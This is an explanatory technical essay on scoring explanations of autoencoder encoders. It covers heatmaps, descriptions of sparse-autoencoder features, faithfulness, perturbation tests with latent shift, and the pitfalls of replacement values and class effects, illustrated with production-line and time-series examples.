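# Measuring the quality of explanations of an autoencoder's encoder

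## What does it mean to explain an encoder?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate copy of the input, called the reconstruction. Each number in the code is a latent feature. Explaining an encoder means describing, in pictures or words, what in the input makes the latent features take the values they do. Several methods produce such explanations, which can conflict, so people who rely on them need a way to measure which is better.

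*Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) describes training as a search for an encoder A and a decoder B that minimise the average of Δ(x, B(A(x))), where x is an input and Δ is the distance between x and its reconstruction. Δ is often the squared difference, summed over all the elements of the input. The data needs no labels because the input is also the target.

Suppose a force sensor on a production line records a curve of 8,192 readings for every part. An encoder might turn each curve into three numbers, from which the decoder must reconstruct all 8,192 readings. Three numbers cannot preserve thousands of arbitrary readings, so training favours an encoder that keeps the main ways in which the curves differ and drops the rest. Nobody chooses what the three numbers represent. One might track the height of a peak, while another mixes the timing of the peak with the slope of the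 tail.

Knab, Marton and colleagues, in *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, used an encoder of this kind on an automotive production line. Their clustering algorithm treats a curve as an outlier when its three numbers fall outside the usual clusters. The algorithm doesn't use the reconstruction, so an engineer who asks why the system flagged a part is asking how the encoder arrived at those three numbers. This is why people often explain the encoder alone. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that practitioners who train an autoencoder to prepare for another task typically keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

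### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has the same two halves but a code that is usually much wider than its input. Its most common use today is on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the usual form of the encoder:

z = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is a list of activations, the numbers inside the language model at one layer while it processes one token (a word or a piece of a word). W is a table of weights with one row per latent feature, b holds one offset per latent feature, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder computes the first latent feature by multiplying each activation by the matching weight in the first row, adding up the products and the first offset, and applying σ to the result. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent feature above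 zero.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latent features on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. A code that wide could simply copy the input, so training needs a constraint besides accurate reconstruction. One option is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error that grows with the total magnitude of the code's values. Another is to keep only the few largest latent features for each input and set the others to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) gives the intuition that a large body of text spans many concepts, but each sentence contains very few of them. The hope is that each latent feature will stand for one concept, which the language model's own neurons often do not. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests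 and Korean text.

The encoder's formula fits on one line and is a complete account of how x becomes z. But x is itself the product of every layer of the language model below that point, and its entries mean nothing to a reader. People want to know which texts make a given latent feature rise. An explanation therefore has to cover the lower layers as well as the encoder, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this may be difficult when the model is highly capable.

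### Heatmaps and descriptions

Explanations of encoders come in two forms. One is a heatmap, which gives every element of one input (a pixel, a time point, a token) a number for its importance. Software draws these numbers as colours behind the data. In Knab and colleagues' heatmap for one faulty part, the colour is darkest between time steps 6,300 and 7,200, where the force curve breaks from its usual pattern. Read literally, this means that those readings mattered more than the others to this curve's code. The heatmap gives no information about other curves, or about what in those readings mattered.

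A description states in words which of all possible inputs activate a latent feature. One latent feature that Bricken and colleagues examined fits its description, "Arabic script", unusually well, but still only approximately. Text in that script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent feature is active. That share is 25% when the latent feature is barely above zero and 98% at its higher values. The latent feature also stayed at zero on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent feature was active.

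Researchers can work out a description like this by hand, but not for tens of thousands of latent features. In the basic automatic method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers show a language model some texts on which the latent feature is high and some on which it is low, then ask it what the first group has in common.

Both forms need a further specification, namely whether they concern one latent feature or the whole code. With a code of three numbers, an engineer can look at three heatmaps or at a single combined one. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the combined version as follows. Write f for the encoder and x for the input of interest, and let

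g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

where x′ is any input and the dot means that one multiplies the two codes number by number and adds up the products. The heatmap of the whole code is then the ordinary heatmap of g, which has only one output. Suppose the code of x is (0, 2, 5). Then g is twice the second latent feature plus five times the third, and for most heatmap methods the combined heatmap is the same weighted sum of the separate ones. A latent feature at zero adds nothing. With methods whose importance numbers sum to the model's output, the combined heatmap sums to the squared length of the code (here 4 + 25 = 29) minus a constant.

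This definition weights each latent feature by its own value, so features with larger scales dominate the combined heatmap. The engineer also wants to know why this part's code lies far from the others, but the heatmap only shows which readings produced the code. A stretch of the curve that contributes heavily to every part's code will be highlighted on normal and faulty parts alike. Knab and colleagues leave explanations of the clusters themselves to future work.

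Separate heatmaps keep more information, but they can be hard to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this even with autoencoders trained to make each latent feature follow a single property of an image, such as the position or size of a shape, which should be the most favourable case. One latent feature depended on the interior of a square in one image but only on its edges in a similar image, and on some images several latent features depended on the same region. Encouraging the features more strongly to follow separate properties did not reliably make their heatmaps less alike, and on one of the two image sets it made them more alike. This happens because an encoder can infer both the position and the size of a shape from its edges, so two latent features can have different meanings but nearly the same heatmap. This is a limit of heatmaps in general, and a better method of drawing them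 would not remove it.

Explanations of sparse autoencoders usually describe one latent feature at a time. Only a few features are active on any token, so in practice an explanation of the token's whole code is a short list of these descriptions.

What activates a latent feature can also differ from what the feature does to the language model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a latent feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they artificially increased its activation, the model produced more words to do with war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but one could not guess either from the other. They conclude that a faithful description should cover both inputs and effects. That seems right for anyone who wants to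 change a model's behaviour, especially because some latent features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. However, the encoder only produces the code. The effects also depend on the decoder and the remaining layers of the language model, so a description of effects needs its own test. Bricken and colleagues ran such a test on the Arabic latent feature by setting it to zero and checking that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

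### Why these explanations are hard to score

Someone reading an explanation of a classifier knows what the explained output represents. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the example of a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can judge whether the highlighted measurements are relevant to that risk. An encoder outputs a code, and the individual numbers in it have no names. Even if a heatmap for the second number is accurate, the reader can't judge whether the highlighted inputs are relevant, because they don't know what the number represents.

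The larger difficulty behind this is that nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. An engineer could mark the stretch of a curve where the fault occurred, but the encoder may have produced its unusual code from some other part of the curve. Descriptions pose a slightly different problem. Anyone with the language model and the encoder can run a text through both and record exactly when a latent feature is active, so the behaviour to be explained is fully observable. But the right sentence to summarise it is missing, and often so is a firm rule for deciding which texts a sentence covers. The Arabic case is easy because the Unicode standard lists which characters belong to the script. Bricken and colleagues say that they picked their detailed examples partly because such rules were available, and that a similarly simple rule would be difficult to write for, say, text about fantasy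 games.

Any score for an explanation of the encoder has to be computed from the code. One could instead blank out the readings that a heatmap marks as important and measure how much the reconstruction error rises, but that error also depends on the decoder. Suppose that blanking out a stretch of the curve moves the third latent feature from 2 to 6, and that the decoder hardly uses this feature. The reconstruction barely changes, so the heatmap looks wrong, even though the code, which the outlier detector reads directly, has changed a lot. Knab and colleagues rejected the reconstruction error for this reason.

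### Faithfulness, plausibility and the quality of the encoder

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right, the obvious substitute when there is no correct answer, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They had models that make predictions in mind, but the distinction applies directly to encoders, with the code in place of the prediction.

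Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that draws heatmaps over text. When the model's answer is correct, the heatmap highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking heatmaps, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no role in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is a persuasive argument against relying on people's impressions, but it does not count against experiments that people run, such as writing new texts that fit a description and checking whether the latent feature activates.

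The best-known description of a latent feature may be plausible without being fully faithful. Anthropic reported a latent feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and other languages, and the examples support that description. But a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time when this latent feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. If that is correct, the description is faithful only to the latent feature's highest values, which are the ones people tend to look at. Plausibility also doesn't help much in choosing between competing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research groups that each produced an apparently valid account of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other.

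Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find inputs on which it fails. They therefore ask for graded measures instead of a yes-or-no judgment. The existing measures are all indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

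A faithful explanation can also look bad. If an encoder's code depends mostly on the first few readings of each force curve, because the sensor drifts as it warms up, a faithful heatmap will highlight those readings. An engineer will probably call the heatmap nonsense, even though it correctly shows that the encoder is bad. A description's low score can also reflect the latent feature more than the description. If a latent feature responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text all at once, every short description of it will fail, however skilled the writer.

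Measuring the encoder separately would help, but that is also hard. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether their autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory, so they relied on several signals, including the reconstruction error and their own reading of the latent features. Artificial data make it easier. Chanin used synthetic activations that are sums of known directions, so one can check whether the encoder activates the right latent features at the right times and, separately, whether the decoder has recovered the right directions. But one can't use the same data to test whether a description is good, because the directions are random and correspond to nothing a person could put into words.

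## How can a heatmap of an encoder be scored?

The usual way to score a heatmap is a perturbation test, which alters the parts of the input that the heatmap marks as important and measures how far the code moves. If those parts determine the code, altering them should move it a long way, and at least further than altering the same number of random input elements.

For a force curve of 8,192 readings, one sorts the readings by their importance in the heatmap, replaces the top few per cent with a neutral value such as zero, and runs the encoder on the result. The distance between the old code and the new one is the latent shift. One then shuffles the heatmap, so that the same importance numbers fall on random readings, and repeats the steps. The resulting latent shift is the random reference. This procedure requires neither the correct explanation nor the decoder.

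### The original test on classifiers

Researchers in computer vision used perturbation tests on image classifiers, where they blacked out the most important pixels and looked for a drop in performance. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, adapted the test to time series. They altered every time point whose importance exceeded a threshold, for example the 90th percentile of the heatmap, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the altered test set. For the random reference they gave the points random importance and altered the same number of them. A heatmap method passes when

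accuracy on the original data ≥ accuracy after random changes > accuracy after guided changes

The experiments tested five heatmap methods on ten datasets. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. SHAP divides the network's output among the input elements, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Saliency maps, DeepLIFT and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) work backwards through the network from output to input.

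The results show why the random reference is necessary. On a small convolutional network, setting the important points to zero lowered accuracy by 0.48 with DeepLIFT and 0.44 with LRP, on a normalised scale averaged over the datasets. Random points lowered it by 0.17 and LIME's points by 0.16, so LIME did no better than chance. Schlegel and colleagues then replaced each point with its inverse (the maximum minus the value) instead of zero. LRP's points now lowered accuracy by 0.39, less than the 0.45 for random points. On a recurrent network, DeepLIFT scored 0.00 whichever way they altered the points.

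A classifier may also respond to slopes and patterns more than to single values. Schlegel and colleagues therefore added two tests that alter a whole stretch of the series after each important point, either by reversing it or by flattening it to its mean. These made the contrast clearer. On the convolutional network, random changes now lowered performance by only 0.15 and 0.10, while changes guided by LRP still lowered it by 0.41 in both tests.

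One also has to decide how many points to alter. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020) proposes three rules as part of a plan for a larger benchmark: the top 5% of points, a threshold based on the heatmap's mean and maximum, and a fixed threshold. On a curve of 8,192 readings, the 5% rule alters about 410. The plan also includes random references with 10% more and 10% fewer points than the heatmap selects, which would show whether a heatmap's advantage is larger than the effect of altering a few extra points.

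### From accuracy to latent shift

An encoder has no accuracy to lose, so Knab and colleagues kept the procedure and measured the latent shift instead. Write t for the original curve, t_r for the curve after random changes and t_c for the curve after changes guided by the heatmap. Let q(a, b) be the Euclidean distance between the codes of a and b, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. They require

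q(t, t) ≤ q(t, t_r) ≤ q(t, t_c)

The left-hand term is the distance from a code to itself, which is zero, so the first inequality always holds. Only the second inequality tests the heatmap, by requiring that random perturbation shift the code no more than explanation-guided perturbation does. The order is the reverse of the one for classifiers because perturbation guided by a good heatmap lowers a classifier's accuracy but increases the distance between codes.

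This version needs no labels, and it scores each curve individually, whereas accuracy needs a whole test set. However, a pass on one curve means very little, so only the pattern over many curves is informative. A meaningless heatmap will beat a shuffled one about half the time, and the inequality also counts ties as passes.

The test suits heatmaps of the encoder, but not every heatmap that people draw for an autoencoder. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) explains the reconstruction error by spreading it back over the input, through the decoder and then the encoder. The paper validates its heatmaps by corrupting known entries of the data, which the heatmap should then highlight. The same check could wrongly penalize a heatmap of the code, because that heatmap explains the whole code and not just the change that the corruption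 caused. It may be right to highlight entries that nobody corrupted.

### Results on the production line

Knab and colleagues' dataset had 18,412 curves of 8,192 readings each. They compared heatmaps with what engineers know about the process and ran the perturbation test on 38 faulty curves and 100 randomly chosen normal ones. They used LIME, SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional network's internal maps by their gradients. They also built an ensemble that rescales the four heatmaps to a common range and averages them at each time step.

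Box plots show the shifts, with one box for the heatmap and one for its shuffled version. The heatmap did better than the shuffled version for all five methods. The boxes were clearly separate for Grad-CAM, SHAP and the ensemble, but overlapped for LIME and LRP.

LIME also did poorly on classifiers, and Schlegel and colleagues attributed this mostly to the large number of time points. A curve with 8,192 time points is especially hard for LIME. SHAP's result also agrees with its results on classifiers, where it beat the random reference on all three types. LRP, however, was among the best methods on the convolutional classifier but among the worst here. A good record on classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on an encoder, even one with a similar architecture.

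Knab and colleagues report no significance test, and checking whether the boxes in their box plots overlap is a poor substitute for one. Codes move easily for some curves and barely move for others, so both boxes can be wide and overlap even if the heatmap beats its shuffled version on nearly every curve. A fairer comparison would count the curves on which the heatmap beats its shuffled version. A meaningless heatmap would do so on about 19 of the 38 faulty curves, and would have less than a 5% chance of doing so on 25 or more. LIME and LRP might well pass such a test.

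Knab and colleagues also found larger shifts for faulty curves than for normal ones, and they take this as a sign that the explanations help to interpret outliers. The size of the shifts alone doesn't show this, because the code of an unusual curve may be easier to move whatever one alters. The relevant quantity is the gap between the heatmap and the random reference. The faulty group is also mixed. The outlier detector caught only 24 of the 38 faulty curves in the test set (63%), so the codes of the other 14 looked normal. Some parts may carry a faulty label because of an error in another process on the line, which the force curve doesn't record.

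All the scores are for combined heatmaps of the whole code. The method works equally well for one latent feature at a time, but Knab and colleagues don't give scores for individual features, so it's unclear whether the heatmaps explain all three numbers in the code or only the one that changes most. They also don't state how many readings they altered or what value they replaced them with. The choice of replacement value can by itself bias a model's output, as *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes for images of tumours.

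### A four-point example

A small example shows what a pass means. Take a series of four points, t1 to t4, and an encoder with two latent features:

code = (3t1 + t2, 2t3)

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the code is (4, 2). The fourth point has no influence. Suppose a heatmap ranks points 1 and 3 first, and we test it by setting two points to zero. There are only six possible pairs, so we can compute every outcome.

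| Points set to zero | New code | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 2) | 4.00 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | 3.61 |
| 1 and 4 | (1, 2) | 3.00 |
| 2 and 3 | (3, 0) | 2.24 |
| 3 and 4 | (4, 0) | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | (3, 2) | 1.00 |
| Mean of all six pairs | | 2.64 |

The heatmap's pair shifts the code by √(3² + 2²) = 3.61, well above the mean of 2.64 for a random pair. So the heatmap passes, but it isn't the best possible, because points 1 and 2 together shift the code by 4.0.

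The heatmap ranks the individual points correctly, since setting points 1, 3, 2 and 4 to zero one at a time shifts the code by 3, 2, 1 and 0. But when two points are set to zero together, the shift also depends on which latent features they feed. Points 1 and 2 feed the same latent feature, so their effects add up to 3 + 1 = 4. Points 1 and 3 feed different latent features, so together they shift the code by a Euclidean distance of only √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. Any heatmap that ranks points by their separate effects would miss the best pair, because it doesn't show how those effects combine.

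The heatmap in the example is also an ordinary one. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, draw a heatmap for each latent feature and merge them. In the example, gradients give the two heatmaps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The mean of their absolute values is (1.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so points 1 and 3 rank highest. Bertolini et al. also consider the plain mean, in which positive and negative importance can cancel, and the variance across latent features, which gives sparser maps. These rules can select different points on real data, so a perturbation test of a merged heatmap partly tests the merging rule.

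With four points, the heatmap's shift is about 71% of the way from chance (2.64) to the best pair (4.0). This percentage can't be calculated for a real curve, because the highest possible shift is unknown. There are far too many ways to choose 410 of 8,192 readings to search them all. Comparing a heatmap with random choices can show that it is useless, and two heatmaps can be compared by their shifts, but the test can't show that no better explanation exists.

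### One number for the whole code

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid merging separate heatmaps by drawing a single one for g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′), the dot product from the previous section. They call this label-free feature importance, with "feature" in the sense of an input element. In the four-point example f(x) is (4, 2), so

g = 4(3t1 + t2) + 2(2t3) = 12t1 + 4t2 + 4t3

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of all zeros, it gives the four points an importance of 12, 4, 4 and 0. These add up to 20, which is the squared length of the code (4² + 2²) minus a constant, here zero. This property is called completeness. The constant is the value of g at the baseline input for Integrated Gradients, and the average of g over the data for SHAP. Plain saliency maps don't satisfy completeness.

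Completeness lets a reader treat importance as a share, so that point 1 accounts for 60% of the total. A complete heatmap still needs a perturbation test, because completeness doesn't show whether the shares went to the right points. Shuffling a heatmap leaves its sum unchanged, so the random reference is just as complete as the original.

The example also shows that the heatmap of g and the latent shift measure slightly different things. The heatmap gives points 2 and 3 equal importance, yet removing points 1 and 2 shifts the code further than removing points 1 and 3. Multiplying out the squared distance shows why:

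‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x′)‖² − 2g(x′)

Both alterations lower g from 20 to 4, but one leaves the code (0, 2), with squared length 4, and the other leaves (1, 0), with squared length 1. The squared shifts are therefore 20 + 4 − 8 = 16 and 20 + 1 − 8 = 13. They differ because the test depends on the length of the remaining code as well as on g, while the heatmap tracks only g.

The difference can be large for a sparse autoencoder, where most latent features are at zero. Suppose an alteration changes the code from (0, 2, 5) to (7, 2, 5). The value of g stays at 29 because the first latent feature had a weight of zero, but the code has moved by 7. Measured by the latent shift, the heatmap has a large effect, even though the latent features that were active before the alteration have not changed. Testing those features separately is a better way to find out why they were active.

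Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that label-free importance doesn't change when one reorders or rotates the axes of the code, which matters because the axes have no fixed meaning. Euclidean distance doesn't change either, but stretching an axis can change both. If the second latent feature in the example were 20t3 instead of 2t3, and the decoder divided it by ten, the autoencoder would reconstruct everything as before. But removing points 1 and 3 would now shift the code by 20.2 and would be the best choice, while removing points 1 and 2 would still shift it by 4. Raw shifts from two different encoders are therefore not comparable.

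### Latent shift on digits and heartbeats

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their heatmaps on three encoders, two of them from autoencoders. The first turned handwritten digits of 784 pixels into a code of 4 numbers. The second turned heartbeats of 140 time steps into 64 numbers. It learned from 2,919 normal heartbeats, and they tested its heatmaps only on abnormal ones. The third encoder was SimCLR, a network that learns by comparing altered copies of the same image. It turned small colour photographs into 512 numbers.

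They altered more and more input elements in order of importance, instead of fixing one threshold, and plotted the average latent shift over the test set. On all three encoders, the shift rose steeply for the first few elements and then more slowly, as expected if the heatmap ranks the influential elements first. Every heatmap method produced significantly larger shifts than random selection, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. These averages over a full test set, with 95% confidence intervals, are firmer evidence than the box plots from the production line. However, they don't show how good the heatmap is for a single input, which is what matters to an engineer inspecting one suspicious part.

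As a further check, they removed the important pixels from the digit images and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Removing these pixels raised the error more than removing random pixels did. This shows that the important pixels carry information that an autoencoder needs and can't easily recover from neighbouring pixels. The result is weaker evidence about the original encoder, because the check uses a new encoder and measures an error that also depends on the decoder.

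### Distance or direction

Replacing Euclidean distance with another measure can reverse the result. In *RELAX*, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) compare codes by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two codes divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the codes point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. They prefer it because earlier work suggests that direction carries most of the meaning in neural networks, because it has no settings to tune, and because many encoders are trained with a cosine measure.

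Wickstrøm and colleagues make their heatmaps with a kind of perturbation test run in reverse. They cover random parts of an image thousands of times, encode each version, and compute its similarity s to the original code. The importance of a pixel is the average of s · M, where M is 1 if the pixel is fully visible and 0 if it is covered. A pixel gets a high value if the code tends to stay the same when the pixel is visible. These values have sampling error. By the bound they derive, their 3,000 masks keep the error for a pixel below about 0.03 with a probability of 99%. They state 0.01, but the same formula would require about 26,500 masks for that. Pixels of nearly equal importance can therefore swap ranks between runs, which can change which pixels a perturbation test alters.

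In the four-point example, removing points 1 and 3 changes the code from (4, 2) to (1, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two codes is 0.89. The average over all six pairs of points is 0.82. A lower similarity means a larger change, so the heatmap does worse than chance by this measure, although it beat chance by Euclidean distance. The results differ because removing points 1 and 3 mostly shortens the code, and cosine similarity ignores length.

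The choice of measure should depend on what people do with the code. The outlier detector on the production line groups codes by how densely they lie together, so a code that shrinks towards zero may leave its cluster, and Euclidean distance is appropriate. In an image search that ranks results by cosine similarity, a change in the code's length doesn't affect the ranking, so a heatmap shouldn't get credit for it.

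### Explaining why a code resembles others

The latent shift measures how far a code moves from where it was, in any direction. The engineer's question was narrower: why this part's code lies far from the others. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, build heatmaps for questions like this. The user picks a set of inputs of interest, the corpus, and a set to contrast it with, the foil. The number to explain is then

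average similarity to the corpus − average similarity to the foil

with cosine similarity between codes. One passes this number to an ordinary heatmap method, just as with g.

A heatmap can be scored with two tests. The deletion test blurs the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important first, and plots some measure of the output as more pixels are blurred. A good heatmap makes the curve fall early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap gives a large area. Using the area avoids having to choose a single number of pixels to alter.

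The contrastive heatmaps beat all the alternatives on every dataset when the measure was the contrast itself. This is a weak result, because the test scored the heatmaps on the same quantity they explain. Lin and colleagues therefore also used the probability that a classifier, working from the code, assigned to the corpus's class. On X-rays of bones and joints, with Integrated Gradients and images from the same class as the corpus, the deletion area was 0.33 for contrastive heatmaps and 0.51 for a cosine version of the label-free ones. The insertion areas were 0.81 and 0.63. The differences were smaller on ImageNet photographs, where the insertion areas were 0.42 and 0.36. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the label-free heatmaps did slightly better at insertion, with 0.40 against 0.39.

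These figures don't show that the label-free heatmaps are less faithful, because those heatmaps show what determines the code as a whole, while the test measured what makes the code look like a particular class. A fair perturbation test has to measure the quantity that the heatmap is meant to explain. For the engineer's question, that quantity is how far the code moves towards or away from the normal cluster, which neither the latent shift nor the published production-line scores capture. The class-probability test also depends on a classifier and labels, so it doesn't test the encoder alone.

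### Recent work on sparse autoencoders

In 2026, researchers applied related tests to sparse autoencoders, though mostly to explanations other than heatmaps. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a perturbation that changes one meaningful attribute of an image and keeps all the others constant. The method first matches latent features to attributes by how often they occur together, then uses the perturbation to check the matches. If the change replaces one attribute with another, the latent features matched to the added attribute should switch on and those matched to the removed one should switch off.

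Unlike the latent shift, this score takes the direction of the change into account, so a latent feature that responds strongly but in the wrong direction counts against the explanation. The altered image also remains plausible, whereas a curve with 410 readings set to zero resembles nothing the encoder has seen. But the method needs annotated attributes and a way to edit one without changing the others. It also tests the meaning people assign to a latent feature, and a feature can follow the right attribute while its heatmap highlights the wrong pixels.

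*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the idea one step later, to a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from the latent features. SHAP estimates how much each latent feature contributes to the probe's prediction. The test switches latent features off or artificially raises them and uses the measured effect as the ground truth. The heatmap methods identified the influential latent features at a rate above chance for what the paper calls insertion edits.

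The paper criticises earlier evaluations for perturbing inputs instead of intervening directly, arguing that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection is reasonable when the explanation concerns latent features, since changing the input changes many of them at once. It is weaker for a heatmap of an encoder, because the input elements are the supposed causes and altering them is the direct intervention.

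## What can make a heatmap score misleading?

The distance a code moves in a perturbation test depends on the heatmap, but also on the values that replace the removed readings, how unlike the encoder's training data the altered curve is, the scale of the code and the random changes used for comparison. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, where the score is based on a prediction rather than a latent shift, so some of it applies to encoders only by analogy.

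### The replacement value

Removing a reading means replacing it with another number, and no number is neutral for every curve. Zero is a common choice, but Schlegel and colleagues warned in their original paper on time series that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly. On a force curve, a zero would mean that the sensor measured no force, which may be what a fault looks like. If an encoder gives such curves unusual codes, inserting zeros may change the code sharply wherever they fall.

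The mean of the series avoids this problem but can fail in the opposite way. In the four-point example, where the code is (3t1 + t2, 2t3) and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), the mean is 1. Replacing any point with 1 changes nothing, so the latent shift is zero for every heatmap and for the random reference. A tie satisfies Knab and colleagues' inequality, so every heatmap passes.

The choice of replacement value can also change which points seem to matter most. Take the same encoder with the input (1, 3, 2, 2), whose mean is 2. Setting the points to zero one at a time shifts the code by 3, 3, 4 and 0, so point 3 matters most. Setting them to the mean shifts it by 3, 1, 0 and 0, so point 1 matters most and point 3 has no effect, because it was already at the mean. Both results are correct, but the first compares the curve with an all-zero curve and the second with a flat curve at its average level.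 The score also depends on how much the point's value changes. Zeroing point 2 shifts the code as much as zeroing point 1 only because point 2's value changes by three times as much.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested seven heatmap methods on three public datasets, using 16 ways to replace points in a time series. They replaced the points each heatmap ranked highest, from the top 1% to the top 75%, and counted how many series changed their predicted class. On FordA, a set of 3,601 sensor curves, the highest-scoring method depended on the replacement. With single points set to zero, Occlusion (which covers parts of the input and measures the effect) changed 2,029 predictions, and the other six methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746. With whole stretches set to a value below the range of the data, Saliency came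 first with 2,088 and Occlusion came last with 1,639. But this second replacement changed predictions only after altering many points. Schlegel and Keim liken it to an adversarial attack, so the higher count is poor evidence that Saliency found the important points.

They recommend using several replacements and aggregating the results, which helps only if the replacements really differ. They got identical results with zero and with the local mean on all three datasets, probably because standardising each series had already set its mean to zero.

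Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that the choice of replacement values can even change the sign of a score. They altered points in order of importance, starting once with the most important and once with the least important, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Their degradation score is the average gap between the two curves. It runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when the order makes no difference, and negative when the probability falls faster if the points ranked least important are altered first. For one network and one heatmap method on the Wafer dataset, the score was 0.33 when they replaced points with a local average and −0.16 when they used random noise.

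Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, compared 23 replacements on five network architectures and found none that was best everywhere. The best choice depended on both the data and what the network had learned. They propose using a set of replacements and giving more weight to those that suit the dataset and model.

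*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* includes replacements that depend on the time step. On the production line, all the force curves follow the same process, so a natural replacement for a reading is the average of the normal curves at that time step. The altered curve would stay close to a realistic one, and the test would better address the engineer's question of what separates this part from the normal ones. It would work poorly for normal parts, though, because their readings would hardly change.

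### Scores that hold for only one class

Baer and colleagues' main finding was that a good average can hide a complete failure on one class. To expose this, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages. If both classes contribute equally many series, this simplifies to

average score − penalty = the lower of the two class averages

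On FordA, one combination of network and heatmap method had an average score of 0.205 with zeros as the replacement, which the penalty reduced to −0.001. One class therefore scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. In general, the penalty lowered the score most for the replacements with the best averages.

The effect probably also explains why, in Schlegel and Keim's results, most combinations of method and single-point replacement changed about 1,743 predictions on FordA and exactly 1,777 on FordB. The smaller class has about 1,754 series in FordA and 1,774 in FordB, based on the proportions that Baer and colleagues give. It looks as if altering enough points pushed every series into the same class, so that the predictions changed only for the other class. Such a count measures class size and contains almost no information about the heatmap.

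Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate certain values with certain classes. If zeros are typical of class 0, replacing points in a class 0 series with zeros can only strengthen the prediction, even if the heatmap found the right points. Their tests with constants from −2 to 2 fit this idea. On FordB, one combination had a penalised score of 0.039 with a constant of 0.5 and −0.076 with −1.

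An encoder has no classes, but its codes form clusters, and the same thing can happen with those. A replacement that resembles a normal curve will pull a faulty part's code towards the normal cluster and leave a normal part's code roughly where it was. This could contribute to the larger shifts that Knab and colleagues found for faulty curves. They plotted the two groups separately, which is the right precaution because only 0.68% of all their curves were faulty, and an average over the whole dataset would barely reflect the faulty parts that engineers care about. For an encoder, one could compute the gap between the heatmap and the random reference in each group and report the smaller gap.

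A difference in scores between classes can also reflect a real difference in heatmap quality. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, built eight artificial datasets by inserting a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a known place in random noise, so they could check directly whether the heatmaps highlighted it. The pattern was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. On seven of the eight datasets, the heatmaps highlighted the pattern better for that class.

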